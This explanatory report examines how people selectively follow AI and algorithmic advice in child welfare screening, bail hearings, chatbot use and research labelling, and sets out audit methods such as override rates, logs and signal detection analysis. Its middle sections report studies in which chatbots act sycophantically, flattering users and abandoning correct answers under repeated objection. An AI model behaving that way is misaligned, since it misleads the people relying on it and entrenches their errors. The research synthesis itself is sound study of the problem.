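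How often workers disagree with the tool is less informative. A Carnegie Mellon University team found that Allegheny's social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Pulitzer Center. The team also found that the tool, in its first years, flagged a disproportionate number of black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations. Some of the disagreements may therefore have corrected a fault in the tool, while others may have come only from habit.

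### Objections based on false beliefs about the tool

Some objections are sincere but based on mistaken beliefs about the tool. Allegheny workers believed that listing more people in a case raised its score. Adding parents, victims or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but adding children lowered it. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance raised a family's score, although the tool had stopped using welfare records in 2018. In Douglas County, a worker said a score was probably low because the only history was a drunk-driving charge, but that tool did not use parents' criminal records.

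Allegheny was partly to blame because it had deliberately told workers little about how the tool worked. The tool's designers feared that workers would manipulate the information they entered. Workers tried to learn how it worked by guessing scores before seeing them and by comparing notes with colleagues. They often guessed well, which may have made them too confident in their explanations for the scores they disliked.

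Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, found similar misunderstandings in interviews with 13 children's services practitioners in the UK and the US. Nine said they combined their tool's advice with their own judgement, five said it had no effect on their decisions, and some said both. Several of those who disregarded it believed it could not use descriptive information, such as what a social worker had noticed on a home visit, but both AI tools in the study drew on case notes. One practitioner refused to let the tool change a decision because she did not want to decide "simply based on everything from the past". She did not know that the tool's data were regularly updated.

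A practitioner may act on a false belief in good faith, so the belief is not necessarily a rationalisation. One way to test this is to correct it. If she objected to the tool because she wrongly believed it ignored case notes, she should then give its scores more weight. If she finds a new objection that leads to the same decision, the first one probably wasn't the reason for her decision.

Allegheny made a change in 2018 that resembles this test. Workers had complained that the tool ignored the current allegation, so the county added the allegation type to the calculation. Several workers were still making the same complaint years later, but that doesn't show the complaint was insincere. Some of them did not know about the change, and others could fairly reply that a label such as "neglect" leaves out most of what a caller says.

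Snow also found that people judged the tools by whether they confirmed expectations. Some practitioners felt comfortable with their tool largely because it agreed with them, while another had doubts because it gave some families high scores that "just really didn't make sense". Snow calls both reactions confirmation bias, but this is hasty because agreement with a competent professional is some evidence that a tool works. One practitioner, who said they could usually predict a very high score from a family's history, liked being right about the scores but still used the unwelcome ones. They said that a score of 20 in a case they had decided to drop "makes me think again", and that the tool reminded them to ask whether they were biased against families they had seen many times.

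### Judges who cite a score or set it aside

Reviewers who have to defend their decisions in public may also use an AI's advice as a reason in itself. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about the risk scores they saw when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Esthappan also observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Judges cited the score when it supported a politically difficult decision. When it didn't, they habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

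Esthappan argues that the scores help judges defend their legitimacy as decision-makers. Judges have to get through many cases quickly, impose the least restrictive conditions and protect the public, and some also face re-election. A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall explained that when a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he would say that the law and the score guided him. He admitted that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification".

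Citing a score only when it helps can be innocent. A judge who says she is releasing someone despite a high score openly disagrees with it. Hall's remark is more revealing because he acknowledged that the score sometimes helped defend a choice the victim opposed. Even so, the score may have been one of his real reasons as well as a convenient one to mention.

The consistency test is easier to apply to another judge, whom Esthappan calls Miller. Miller said that judges who were going to release someone without requiring money should follow the tool, because its large amount of data made it "more accurate than your gut". In other cases, Miller thought judges should sometimes depart from the recommendation when it didn't match what they saw. But the tool's other scores are based on the same data. If the data make the tool more accurate than a judge's instinct, they are also a reason to follow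 it when the judge would prefer to detain. Miller might reply that instinct is more useful in serious cases, but would need evidence for that.

Judge Garcia objected to both high and low scores. She dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a defendant with a low score who had allegedly used a gun with a high-capacity magazine. The tool did not take weapons into account, so she had a specific reason to think the score missed something important. Her objection to counting old convictions is harder to assess, because the study does not show whether she applied it consistently by also discounting high scores based on old convictions when she wanted to detain someone.

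Reviewers can also drop their doubts about a score when those doubts become inconvenient. Judge Brown said he checked whether he agreed with the reasons behind high scores. He also said that scores were most useful when he had no time to read the file, and so could not make that check.

Esthappan concludes that judges use the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The examples are more mixed, since Hall used a score to resist a victim's demand for detention and Garcia rejected one that supported strict conditions. The interviews can't show whether selective use is more often punitive or lenient. Esthappan acknowledges that they also don't measure how the judges' use of scores affected who was released.

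### What reviewers say and what they do

People's accounts of their own decisions can be wrong even when they have no obvious reason to mislead anyone. One Allegheny call screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. In the same study, researchers watched the screener recommend no investigation, see a high score and switch to recommending one. The score was not high enough to make an investigation mandatory, but the screener said, "I have to recommend it".

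One of Snow's practitioners similarly contradicted herself. She said that risk flags from her tool would not guide her decisions. Snow then described an imaginary child who had five flags, although the practitioner's own contact with the child had given no cause for concern, and the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. In another scenario, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance, but she treated him as high risk because attendance can be a sign of domestic abuse. She trusted the tool over her own knowledge only in the first case, but both decisions led to more intervention, so caution explains them better than any settled view of the tool. These were hypothetical answers from one person, but they show why it helps to compare a reviewer's reasons across cases.

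Sometimes the real reason has little to do with the family. Some Allegheny workers followed high scores against their own judgement because they believed managers were watching how often they overrode the tool. A supervisor screened out a case with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening caseworkers. Someone who saw only these decisions might conclude that the workers trusted the tool and the supervisor thought the child was safe.

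The written record would be a poor guide to these motives. Allegheny required supervisors to explain why they screened out a case with a score of 18 or more, but not why they followed such a score and sent the case for investigation. An auditor could read their objections to the high scores they rejected, but could not tell whether they had overlooked the same flaws in the high scores they accepted.

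## Asking again until the AI agrees

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can object to it, reword the question to invite the answer they want, ask again or try another company's model. They can then act on the answer they like and ignore the others. A caseworker who dislikes a family's risk score can reject it, but she can't argue with it or ask for another.

A reviewer who selectively follows a fixed score leaves a record of overrides. But a chatbot user who discards four answers and follows the fifth looks like someone who asked once and accepted the reply, unless somebody keeps the logs.

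It is also harder to tell whether the user or the chatbot caused the agreement. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a user may get the answer she wanted without trying to steer the conversation.

### Leading questions

The wording of a question can influence the advice before the AI gives any. One chatbot user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether they are an allergen, so that the question doesn't reveal which answer you want to hear.

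People often ask leading questions without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine, and what they would type into Google to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the search terms leaned one way, for instance by asking only about risks. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm their belief, and excluding them made little difference to the results.

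To measure the effect of a leading question, the researchers randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposing queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Because the assignment was random, earlier beliefs can't explain the difference. In a similar experiment with Google, 52% of students who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

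Each step therefore has good evidence, but together the steps explain only a little of why people keep their opinions. In another experiment, some people searched for information about caffeine in their own words, while others used a balanced search term. A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards in the first group and 0.55 in the second. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 0.05 of the 0.64, so most of them would apparently have kept most of their opinion whatever they typed.

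### Arguing with the answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when agreement is unwarranted. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have measured it in very different ways, including by testing whether a model accepts false claims, takes the user's side in a personal conflict or leaves the user's assumptions unquestioned. Training may encourage it, because developers use people's ratings to improve their models and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a more truthful one.

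In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave factual questions to GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, and then repeatedly challenged its answers on behalf of a user who favoured a wrong one. They compared the ordinary model with three versions instructed to be more or less agreeable. They also ran a separate test of general knowledge without objections.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on the general-knowledge test | Accuracy after repeated objections |
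|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The four versions had about the same knowledge, so the large differences in the last column come mainly from how readily they changed their answers when challenged. The 40% that the ordinary model ended up getting wrong may include some answers that were wrong from the start. Still, a user who keeps objecting to its correct answers can expect it to abandon some of them.

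Users are often right to object. If a doctor tells a chatbot about a test result it didn't have, its answer should change. Naveed and Fain told the accuracy-first version to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, and the same standard is a sensible test of the user's behaviour. A user who says only "are you sure?" has offered neither, so she should not treat a changed answer as new support for her view.

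Conversation can also move users towards the AI's recommendation. In the ranking experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the researchers told a chatbot which order of three stocks to argue for, so participants could not change its recommendation just by persisting. When the chatbot tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Unlike a fixed score, a chatbot can answer objections, and its replies may be persuasive whether or not its recommendation is right.

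### Asking the same question again

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. As *How to Ask the AI* (2026) points out, the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing the answer the user wants, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of getting it at least once in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 20% chance per try, five tries give 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

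| Chance on each try | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

An answer that a user got only by asking repeatedly is much weaker evidence than the same answer on the first try. Suppose a manager hopes that a contract lets her cancel a payment and thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. A chatbot says "yes" 80% of the time if the contract allows it and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If she asks once and gets a "yes", she should be 80% sure that the contract allows it.

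Now suppose she will ask up to five times and stop at the first "yes". She is almost certain to get one if the contract allows cancellation, but she will also get one 67% of the time if it doesn't. A colleague who knows only that this method produced a "yes" should be about 60% sure that the contract allows cancellation. If the first four answers were "no" and the manager remembers them, she should be less than 2% sure. But someone who is shown only the fifth answer and assumes she asked once will be 80% sure.

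These figures assume that the tries are independent, which real ones are not. A model may often give the wanted answer to some questions and rarely give it to others. If the chance is 35% for half of a user's questions and 5% for the other half, the average is still 20%, but five tries produce the wanted answer only 56% of the time. If the model always repeats itself, asking again gives the user no new answers to choose from and no new information.

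Within one conversation, the model's answers also depend on its earlier ones and on the user's objections. In the test by Naveed and Fain, the accuracy-first version changed its answer in the opening turn in 714 of 3,160 cases (23%) and in the next turn in 209 of the remaining 2,446 (9%). Persistence worked much better with the strongly sycophantic version, whose rate rose from 40% to 77%.

A user can avoid this dependence by starting a new conversation. One Reddit user in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) did so to escape bias from the earlier discussion, which is a good reason. But a user can also start over to get rid of an answer she didn't like.

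There is little direct evidence about how often people ask until they get the answer they want. Leung and Urminsky came closest when they had about half of 130 participants do a second Google search about caffeine. The correlation between initial and final beliefs was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, a difference that could be due to chance. The second search evidently didn't broaden people's views much. But the researchers told them to search again, so the result doesn't show that people keep searching because they are dissatisfied.

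### Switching models and prompts

People can also get a new answer by switching to another model, and researchers who use AI to label text have many models and prompts to choose from. Suppose a political scientist expects Conservative manifestos to contain more right-wing statements about the economy than Labour ones. She has a model label each sentence, then tests whether the difference between the parties is statistically significant. If it isn't, she can reword the prompt or use another model and run the test again.

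In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from such choices, whether or not the researcher intends them. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social-science research and ran them with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

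A researcher who wanted a particular wrong conclusion could usually get it. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the labels did show an effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced the rate of false effects to 69.7% and the rate of hidden effects to 68.1%.

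Honest researchers also risked reaching wrong conclusions. A researcher using one of the prompts with GPT-4o, the most reliable model, would have found an effect in 26% of the cases where none existed. She would have missed 32% of the real effects and got the direction of another 4% wrong. Baumann and colleagues combine these errors into an overall risk of about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

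Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a difference just misses significance with human labels but just reaches it with AI labels, that counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the two sets of labels may be nearly the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they remained frequent further from it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

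The tries were also far from independent. On average, a single combination using one of the seven best models produced a false effect about 27% of the time. With at least 35 combinations, independent tries would have produced one for practically every hypothesis. The actual figure was 69.7%, about what four independent tries would give. The models evidently tended to make the same mistakes, so a dishonest researcher gains less by switching models, and an honest one can take less reassurance from agreement among them.

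Users in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* recommend asking several models as a way to spot bias. This can be a sound check, depending on when the user stops and which answers she counts. Suppose three models each have an independent 20% chance of giving the answer she hopes for. If she stops at the first one that does, she will get that answer 49% of the time. If she decides beforehand to ask all three and follow the majority, she will get it only 10% of the time.

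### How agreement affects users

People tend to trust advice more when it agrees with them, so a sycophantic chatbot may seem more objective. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants saw those chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased, although the researchers had made both kinds one-sided.

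In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In the experiments, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. In the paper's 2025 version, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality.

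Naveed and Fain found a similar preference when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of their four chatbot versions. Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary model, rating them 3.73 and 4.26 on average on a five-point scale. They also became less confident in their opinions after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. However, the instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the tone. The policy questions also had no correct answers, so the ratings don't show that people prefer false answers to true ones.

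These experiments mainly compare one kind of chatbot with another. To find out whether people would have decided better without any chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in that leaning.

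The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, probably because the other 38% of the arguments included points that users had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, users' errors became smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to grow.

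With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments were supportive and the benefit disappeared, leaving the gap about the same as when people decided alone. Participants became more certain of their choices after talking to either chatbot, but the more sycophantic one increased their certainty more while apparently reducing their errors less. This is a problem for reviewers, who are supposed to recognize when a decision needs a second look.

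Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In the other ratings, Naveed and Fain also found no sign that people preferred extra sycophancy to the ordinary amount. People seem to dislike a chatbot that challenges them more than they are used to, but they don't seem to want one that flatters them more.

The experiment is the best evidence that ordinary sycophancy doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, but it doesn't test what happens when people keep asking until the AI agrees. Conversations lasted at most four minutes, and participants couldn't start again or look for a more agreeable model. Most had little reason beyond a small payment to care which answer was right. A user with a strong stake in the answer could have ignored the opposing arguments and kept asking.

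### What the user does and what the model does

To separate the user's influence from the model's, researchers have to hold one of them fixed while they vary the other.

| Study | Held fixed or left to chance | Varied | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and Urminsky, ChatGPT replies | Who saw which reply | The direction of the question | The effect of a leading question |
| Leung and Urminsky, custom chatbot | Users wrote their own questions | How broad the answer was | The model's effect |
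| Conlon and Schwardmann | Who talked to which chatbot | How sycophantic it was | The model's effect |
| Baumann and colleagues | The texts and hypotheses | The model and prompt | How much a user could gain by choosing |

In the custom-chatbot experiment, 793 people each wrote a question about how age affects mental ability. The chatbot answered it either narrowly or from several perspectives. People who got the broad answer had a more positive view of ageing afterwards (3.98 compared with 3.40), although both groups had worded their own questions. A leading question therefore does less harm if the model answers it from several perspectives.

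Baumann and colleagues isolate the researcher's role. The models labelled texts without being told what the researcher hoped to find, so they could not adjust their labels to suit it. Any bias towards a favoured conclusion would have to come from the researcher's choice among the results. The study measured what researchers could do, but it does not estimate how many do it.

The model can also mislead a user who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people use a chatbot to help find a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were all even. If someone guesses that the numbers must rise by two and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits the guess but can't show that it is too narrow. Only 5.9% of people using an ordinary GPT chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted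 the rule. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess.

This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result because the comparisons differ. They compared advice from a chatbot with no advice, while Batista and Griffiths compared it with better evidence. A sycophantic chatbot can improve on a person's unaided judgement and still leave her much worse informed than an impartial source would.

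Repeated exchanges, in which the person and the AI can influence each other, have received less attention. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from an ongoing experiment on AI-supported reasoning over several rounds. Confirmation bias in people's overall beliefs persisted, and neither using the AI nor getting guidance on how to prompt it changed the bias significantly. If this holds up, it would suggest that the bias comes mainly from the user. But a non-significant result from unfinished research can't rule out that the AI substantially increases or reduces the bias.

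The two may be impossible to separate outside experiments. In 2025 Changhan Kim, chief executive of the games company Krafton, wanted to avoid paying up to $250 million to the former owners of a studio it had bought. The payment depended on the studio's sales. According to a March 2026 Delaware court opinion, a colleague warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which replied that the payment would be "difficult to cancel".

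Kim later asked a different question: how to proceed if the two sides couldn't reach a deal. ChatGPT produced a plan to pressure the studio, and Krafton followed most of it. As Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger report in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, the court ruled that Krafton had broken the contract and gave the studio's chief executive his job back.

Kim chose the new question, but ChatGPT had suggested the task force that Krafton set up to renegotiate the payment or take over the studio. The opinion doesn't say that he repeated his first question until he got a better answer, and he had deleted that chat.

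## How to detect selective adherence

An organisation can look for selective adherence in the records it already keeps or test its reviewers with an experiment. Using existing records takes little extra work, but a pattern that looks like selective adherence can have many other explanations. The reviewers may have known something the AI didn't, or the AI may have been worse at one kind of recommendation than another. Experiments rule out these explanations by controlling the case, the advice or the reviewer's stake in the outcome.

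### Override rates by direction

The simplest test is to count overrides separately for each kind of recommendation. ICE officers, for example, rejected most of their tool's recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them, a difference that a single override rate would not have shown.

A gap like that is worth investigating, but it can have an innocent explanation. Suppose an AI advises a benefits office, and 30% of its recommendations to pay a claim are wrong, compared with 5% of its recommendations to deny one. A perfect reviewer would override 30% of the recommendations to pay and 5% of the recommendations to deny, and would look biased against claimants. To check, the office could have other staff decide a random sample of the same claims without seeing the AI's advice or the reviewer's decision. If they find that the AI's recommendations to pay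 and to deny are wrong equally often, selective adherence becomes a much more likely explanation for the gap.

The office should also calculate the rates for each reviewer, because opposite biases can cancel out in the average.

### Logs of how people review

Software can record how long reviewers spend on each recommendation, whether they open the explanation, and which chatbot answers they discard. These logs can reveal selectivity before the decision, such as when loan officers in Chan's study avoided explanations that might have given them a reason not to follow a profitable recommendation.

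Time is the least reliable of these measures because even an unbiased reviewer needs longer when the AI disagrees with her. Extra time also doesn't guarantee a better review. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles with different kinds of AI support. Those who got a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average to decide, and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

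Opening an explanation is a deliberate choice, so logs of which explanations a reviewer opens can show selective checking. A reviewer who opens 60% of the explanations for unwelcome advice and 10% of those for welcome advice is checking the two unequally. This is partly justified, because disagreeing with advice is a good reason to read the AI's explanation for it. The difference is stronger evidence of selective adherence if her decisions also show that she misses more errors in the advice she doesn't check.

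For chatbots, the log needs to include every attempt. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers suit a user. She asks again after 60% of the unwelcome answers and 10% of the welcome ones, and acts on the first answer she doesn't discard. If the attempts are independent, about 69% of the answers she acts on will suit her. The full log would include the answers she discarded, unless she had deleted some chats or used another company's model on her own phone.

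### Outcome tests and outcomes nobody sees

An outcome test checks whether a reviewer's overrides turned out to be right. If she needs stronger evidence to reject advice she likes, she will reject it only when the AI's mistake is obvious, so those overrides should be right more often than her overrides of advice she dislikes. For example, she might be right in 50 of 95 overrides of advice she likes (53%) but only 80 of 260 overrides of advice she dislikes (31%).

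A reviewer's overrides can be right more often for congenial advice than for uncongenial advice even if she applies the same standard to both. Suppose she overrides the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right, and her estimates are accurate. When she overrides congenial advice, she is always 90% sure it is wrong. When she overrides uncongenial advice, she is 90% sure half the time and 60% sure the other half. Her overrides will be right 90% of the time for congenial advice and 75% for uncongenial advice. A fairer test would compare only her closest calls, but records rarely show which those were.

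A bigger problem is that many outcomes never become known, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

Suppose an AI recommends releasing 200 defendants. A judge releases 120 of them, of whom 12 get into trouble, and detains the other 80. If those 80 had the same 10% risk as the rest, she detained about 72 people who would have stayed out of trouble. If their risk was 50%, she was right to see them as riskier. The court's records fit both possibilities, because nobody can observe what the 80 would have done if released. A judge who prefers to detain people will therefore be hard to check when she overrides advice she dislikes. If she overrides advice to detain someone, the court can see whether that person gets into trouble.

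Angelova and colleagues handled this problem by using the cases of very lenient judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done. This method works only where courts assign cases more or less at random and some judges release nearly everyone. A lender can test its decisions more directly by approving a small random sample of the applications its staff rejected and seeing who repays. A court could not do the same with defendants it considers dangerous. When the right answer doesn't depend on the future, such as whether a claim meets the rules, experts can recheck a sample of both kinds of decision.

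### Recording the first judgement

An organisation can find out which advice matches a reviewer's view by asking for her judgement before showing her the AI's. It should also ask how sure she is, as Huang and colleagues did with the Danish doctors, because only her confidence can change when the AI's judgement matches hers.

With both estimates, an auditor can calculate how much weight the reviewer gave the advice:

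weight = change in the logarithm of her odds ÷ change that Bayes' rule requires

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, whichever answer it gives. Its agreement should multiply the reviewer's odds of being right by 4, and its disagreement should divide them by 4. If she starts out 70% sure, she should be about 90% sure after agreement and 37% sure after disagreement. If she ends up 90% sure after agreement but 55% sure after disagreement, she has given agreement almost its full weight of 1 but disagreement a weight of only 0.47.

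A reviewer can reasonably trust an unfamiliar AI less after it contradicts her, but that doesn't justify giving its disagreement less weight than its agreement. If she doubts the AI is right 80% of the time, its agreement should also count for less in the case she is deciding. If she thinks it shares her blind spots, its agreement should move her less than its disagreement. She has a better excuse if she thinks the AI is less reliable when it gives one particular answer. The auditor can test this by looking at reviewers who chose that answer before seeing the advice. If they also give that answer less weight when the AI recommends it, they probably do so because of the answer itself.

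An auditor should check whether reviewers treat advice that suits them differently from advice that doesn't, because poor updating alone doesn't show selectivity. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. People can make both mistakes without preferring either answer.

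Asking reviewers for a first judgement may also change the review, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it. The cases where an AI agrees with a reviewer differ from those where it disagrees, since disagreements are more common in difficult cases.

### Changing only the name or only the advice

Researchers can remove other differences between cases by using the same file and changing one detail. To test for stereotypes, they give two groups of reviewers files that differ only in the person's name. Each reviewer should see only one version, or she may guess the purpose of the test.

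To subtract plain discrimination, which the Dutch teacher experiments could not do, researchers also need reviewers who see the two names without any advice:

effect of the name on use of the advice = gap between names with advice − gap between names without advice

This requires a much larger experiment. If 12% of people follow a low score for one name and 8% for the other, researchers need about 1,800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a 4-point difference between two such gaps, they need about 7,000, because they must estimate four rates instead of two and each adds uncertainty. Names can also suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so it helps to use several names for each group.

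Alternatively, researchers can give every reviewer the same file and randomly vary the advice, so that half see a recommendation to pay the claim and the rest see one to deny it. Advice that suits the reviewer is then equally likely in easy and difficult cases. If advice to deny sways reviewers who expected a denial more than advice to pay does, the difficulty of the cases can't explain the difference. But researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether the reviewers made good use of the advice.

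### Seeding errors in both directions

A seeded error is a mistake that an auditor puts into AI advice to see whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's test of its coding agent used one kind, a dangerous command that users should have rejected. To detect selective adherence, an auditor needs both wrong and correct advice, each including some that reviewers would welcome and some that they would not.

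In a yes-or-no task, a test for selective adherence should define congenial advice by something outside the case, such as a stake in the outcome or a known policy of the office, and not by the reviewer's first judgement of each case. With that second definition, a reviewer who ignored the AI and kept her first answer would catch every uncongenial error and no congenial ones, so she would look selective.

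Imagine a benefits office whose managers want to pay fewer claims, so its staff welcome advice to deny a claim. An auditor takes 400 closed claims, half of them valid, and writes the AI's advice herself. Because the claims are closed, nobody loses money if a reviewer misses an error.

| AI's advice | Claims | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly says "pay" (uncongenial error) | 100 | 80 |
| Wrongly says "deny" (congenial error) | 100 | 50 |
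| Correctly says "pay" | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly says "deny" | 100 | 5 |

Reviewers catch 80% of the uncongenial errors and 50% of the congenial ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100) = 0.30 ± 0.13

or about 17 to 43 points. This treats every decision as independent. If a handful of reviewers made all 400, the auditor should calculate a gap for each person and see how much the gaps vary.

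Claimants bear most of the cost. Reviewers deny 70 of the 200 valid claims but pay only 25 of the 200 invalid ones.

### Did reviewers miss the errors or let them pass?

A reviewer may overlook an error, or she may notice something odd and decide that it isn't enough to reject the advice. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, distinguishes between these two cases. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how well people catch inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

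The theory assumes that every recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look bad and some wrong ones look fine. She rejects any recommendation that looks more suspicious than her threshold. The calculation uses two rates from the audit:

- The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects.
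- The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct recommendations that she rejects.

The function *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong advice from correct advice, and it is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The threshold measures how much evidence she needs before she rejects advice. It is 0 if she is as likely to accept wrong advice as to reject correct advice, and positive if she is reluctant to reject.

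| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncongenial advice ("pay") | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Congenial advice ("deny") | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

The office's reviewers spot errors in congenial and uncongenial advice about equally well, but they demand more evidence before they reject congenial advice. If they had wrongly rejected 20% of the correct advice of each kind, their sensitivity to errors in congenial advice would have been only 0.84. That would suggest that they checked congenial advice less carefully, or that the auditor had made the errors in it harder to see.

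An audit of this size measures the thresholds better than the sensitivities. The 95% interval for the difference in thresholds is about 0.5 to 1.1, so the difference is clear. But the true sensitivities could differ by about 0.6 in either direction.

Some studies define a hit differently, so the sign of *c* can change meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as reviewers, also counts rejecting a wrong recommendation as a hit. Benk and Miller counted finding a theme in a word puzzle as a hit. They found that AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for reporting a theme but did not significantly affect sensitivity.

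Research on news has found a pattern similar to the one in the invented audit. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 American Democrats and Republicans judge whether 80 headlines were true. They measured bias as the difference between each person's threshold for calling a headline true when it suited their party and when it didn't. The average difference was 0.66. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, congenial headlines changed people's thresholds but had no clear effect on their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found an effect on both, but the effect on overall belief was about eight times the effect on sensitivity (0.66 compared with 0.08). These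 people were judging headlines and politicians' statements, so reviewers of AI advice may behave differently.

If a reviewer catches every error, or none, *z* is infinite. Hubeny and colleagues avoid this by replacing a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases, so someone who catches all 20 errors gets a hit rate of 97.5%. Across two studies, they found no robust link between people's bias and any of 15 personality traits and thinking styles, so an employer is unlikely to identify selective reviewers with a questionnaire.

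### What the audit leaves open

The benefits office's reviewers may lean towards denial whatever the AI recommends, and give its advice to approve the same weight as its advice to deny. If so, they are not using the advice selectively. To check this, the auditor would need to have some reviewers decide similar claims without advice.

| Share of claims denied | Valid claims | Invalid claims |
|---|---|---|
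| AI says "pay" | 20% | 80% |
| AI says "deny" | 50% | 95% |
| No advice, if reviewers ignore "pay" and follow "deny" | 20% | 80% |
| No advice, if they lean towards denial and use both | 34% | 89% |

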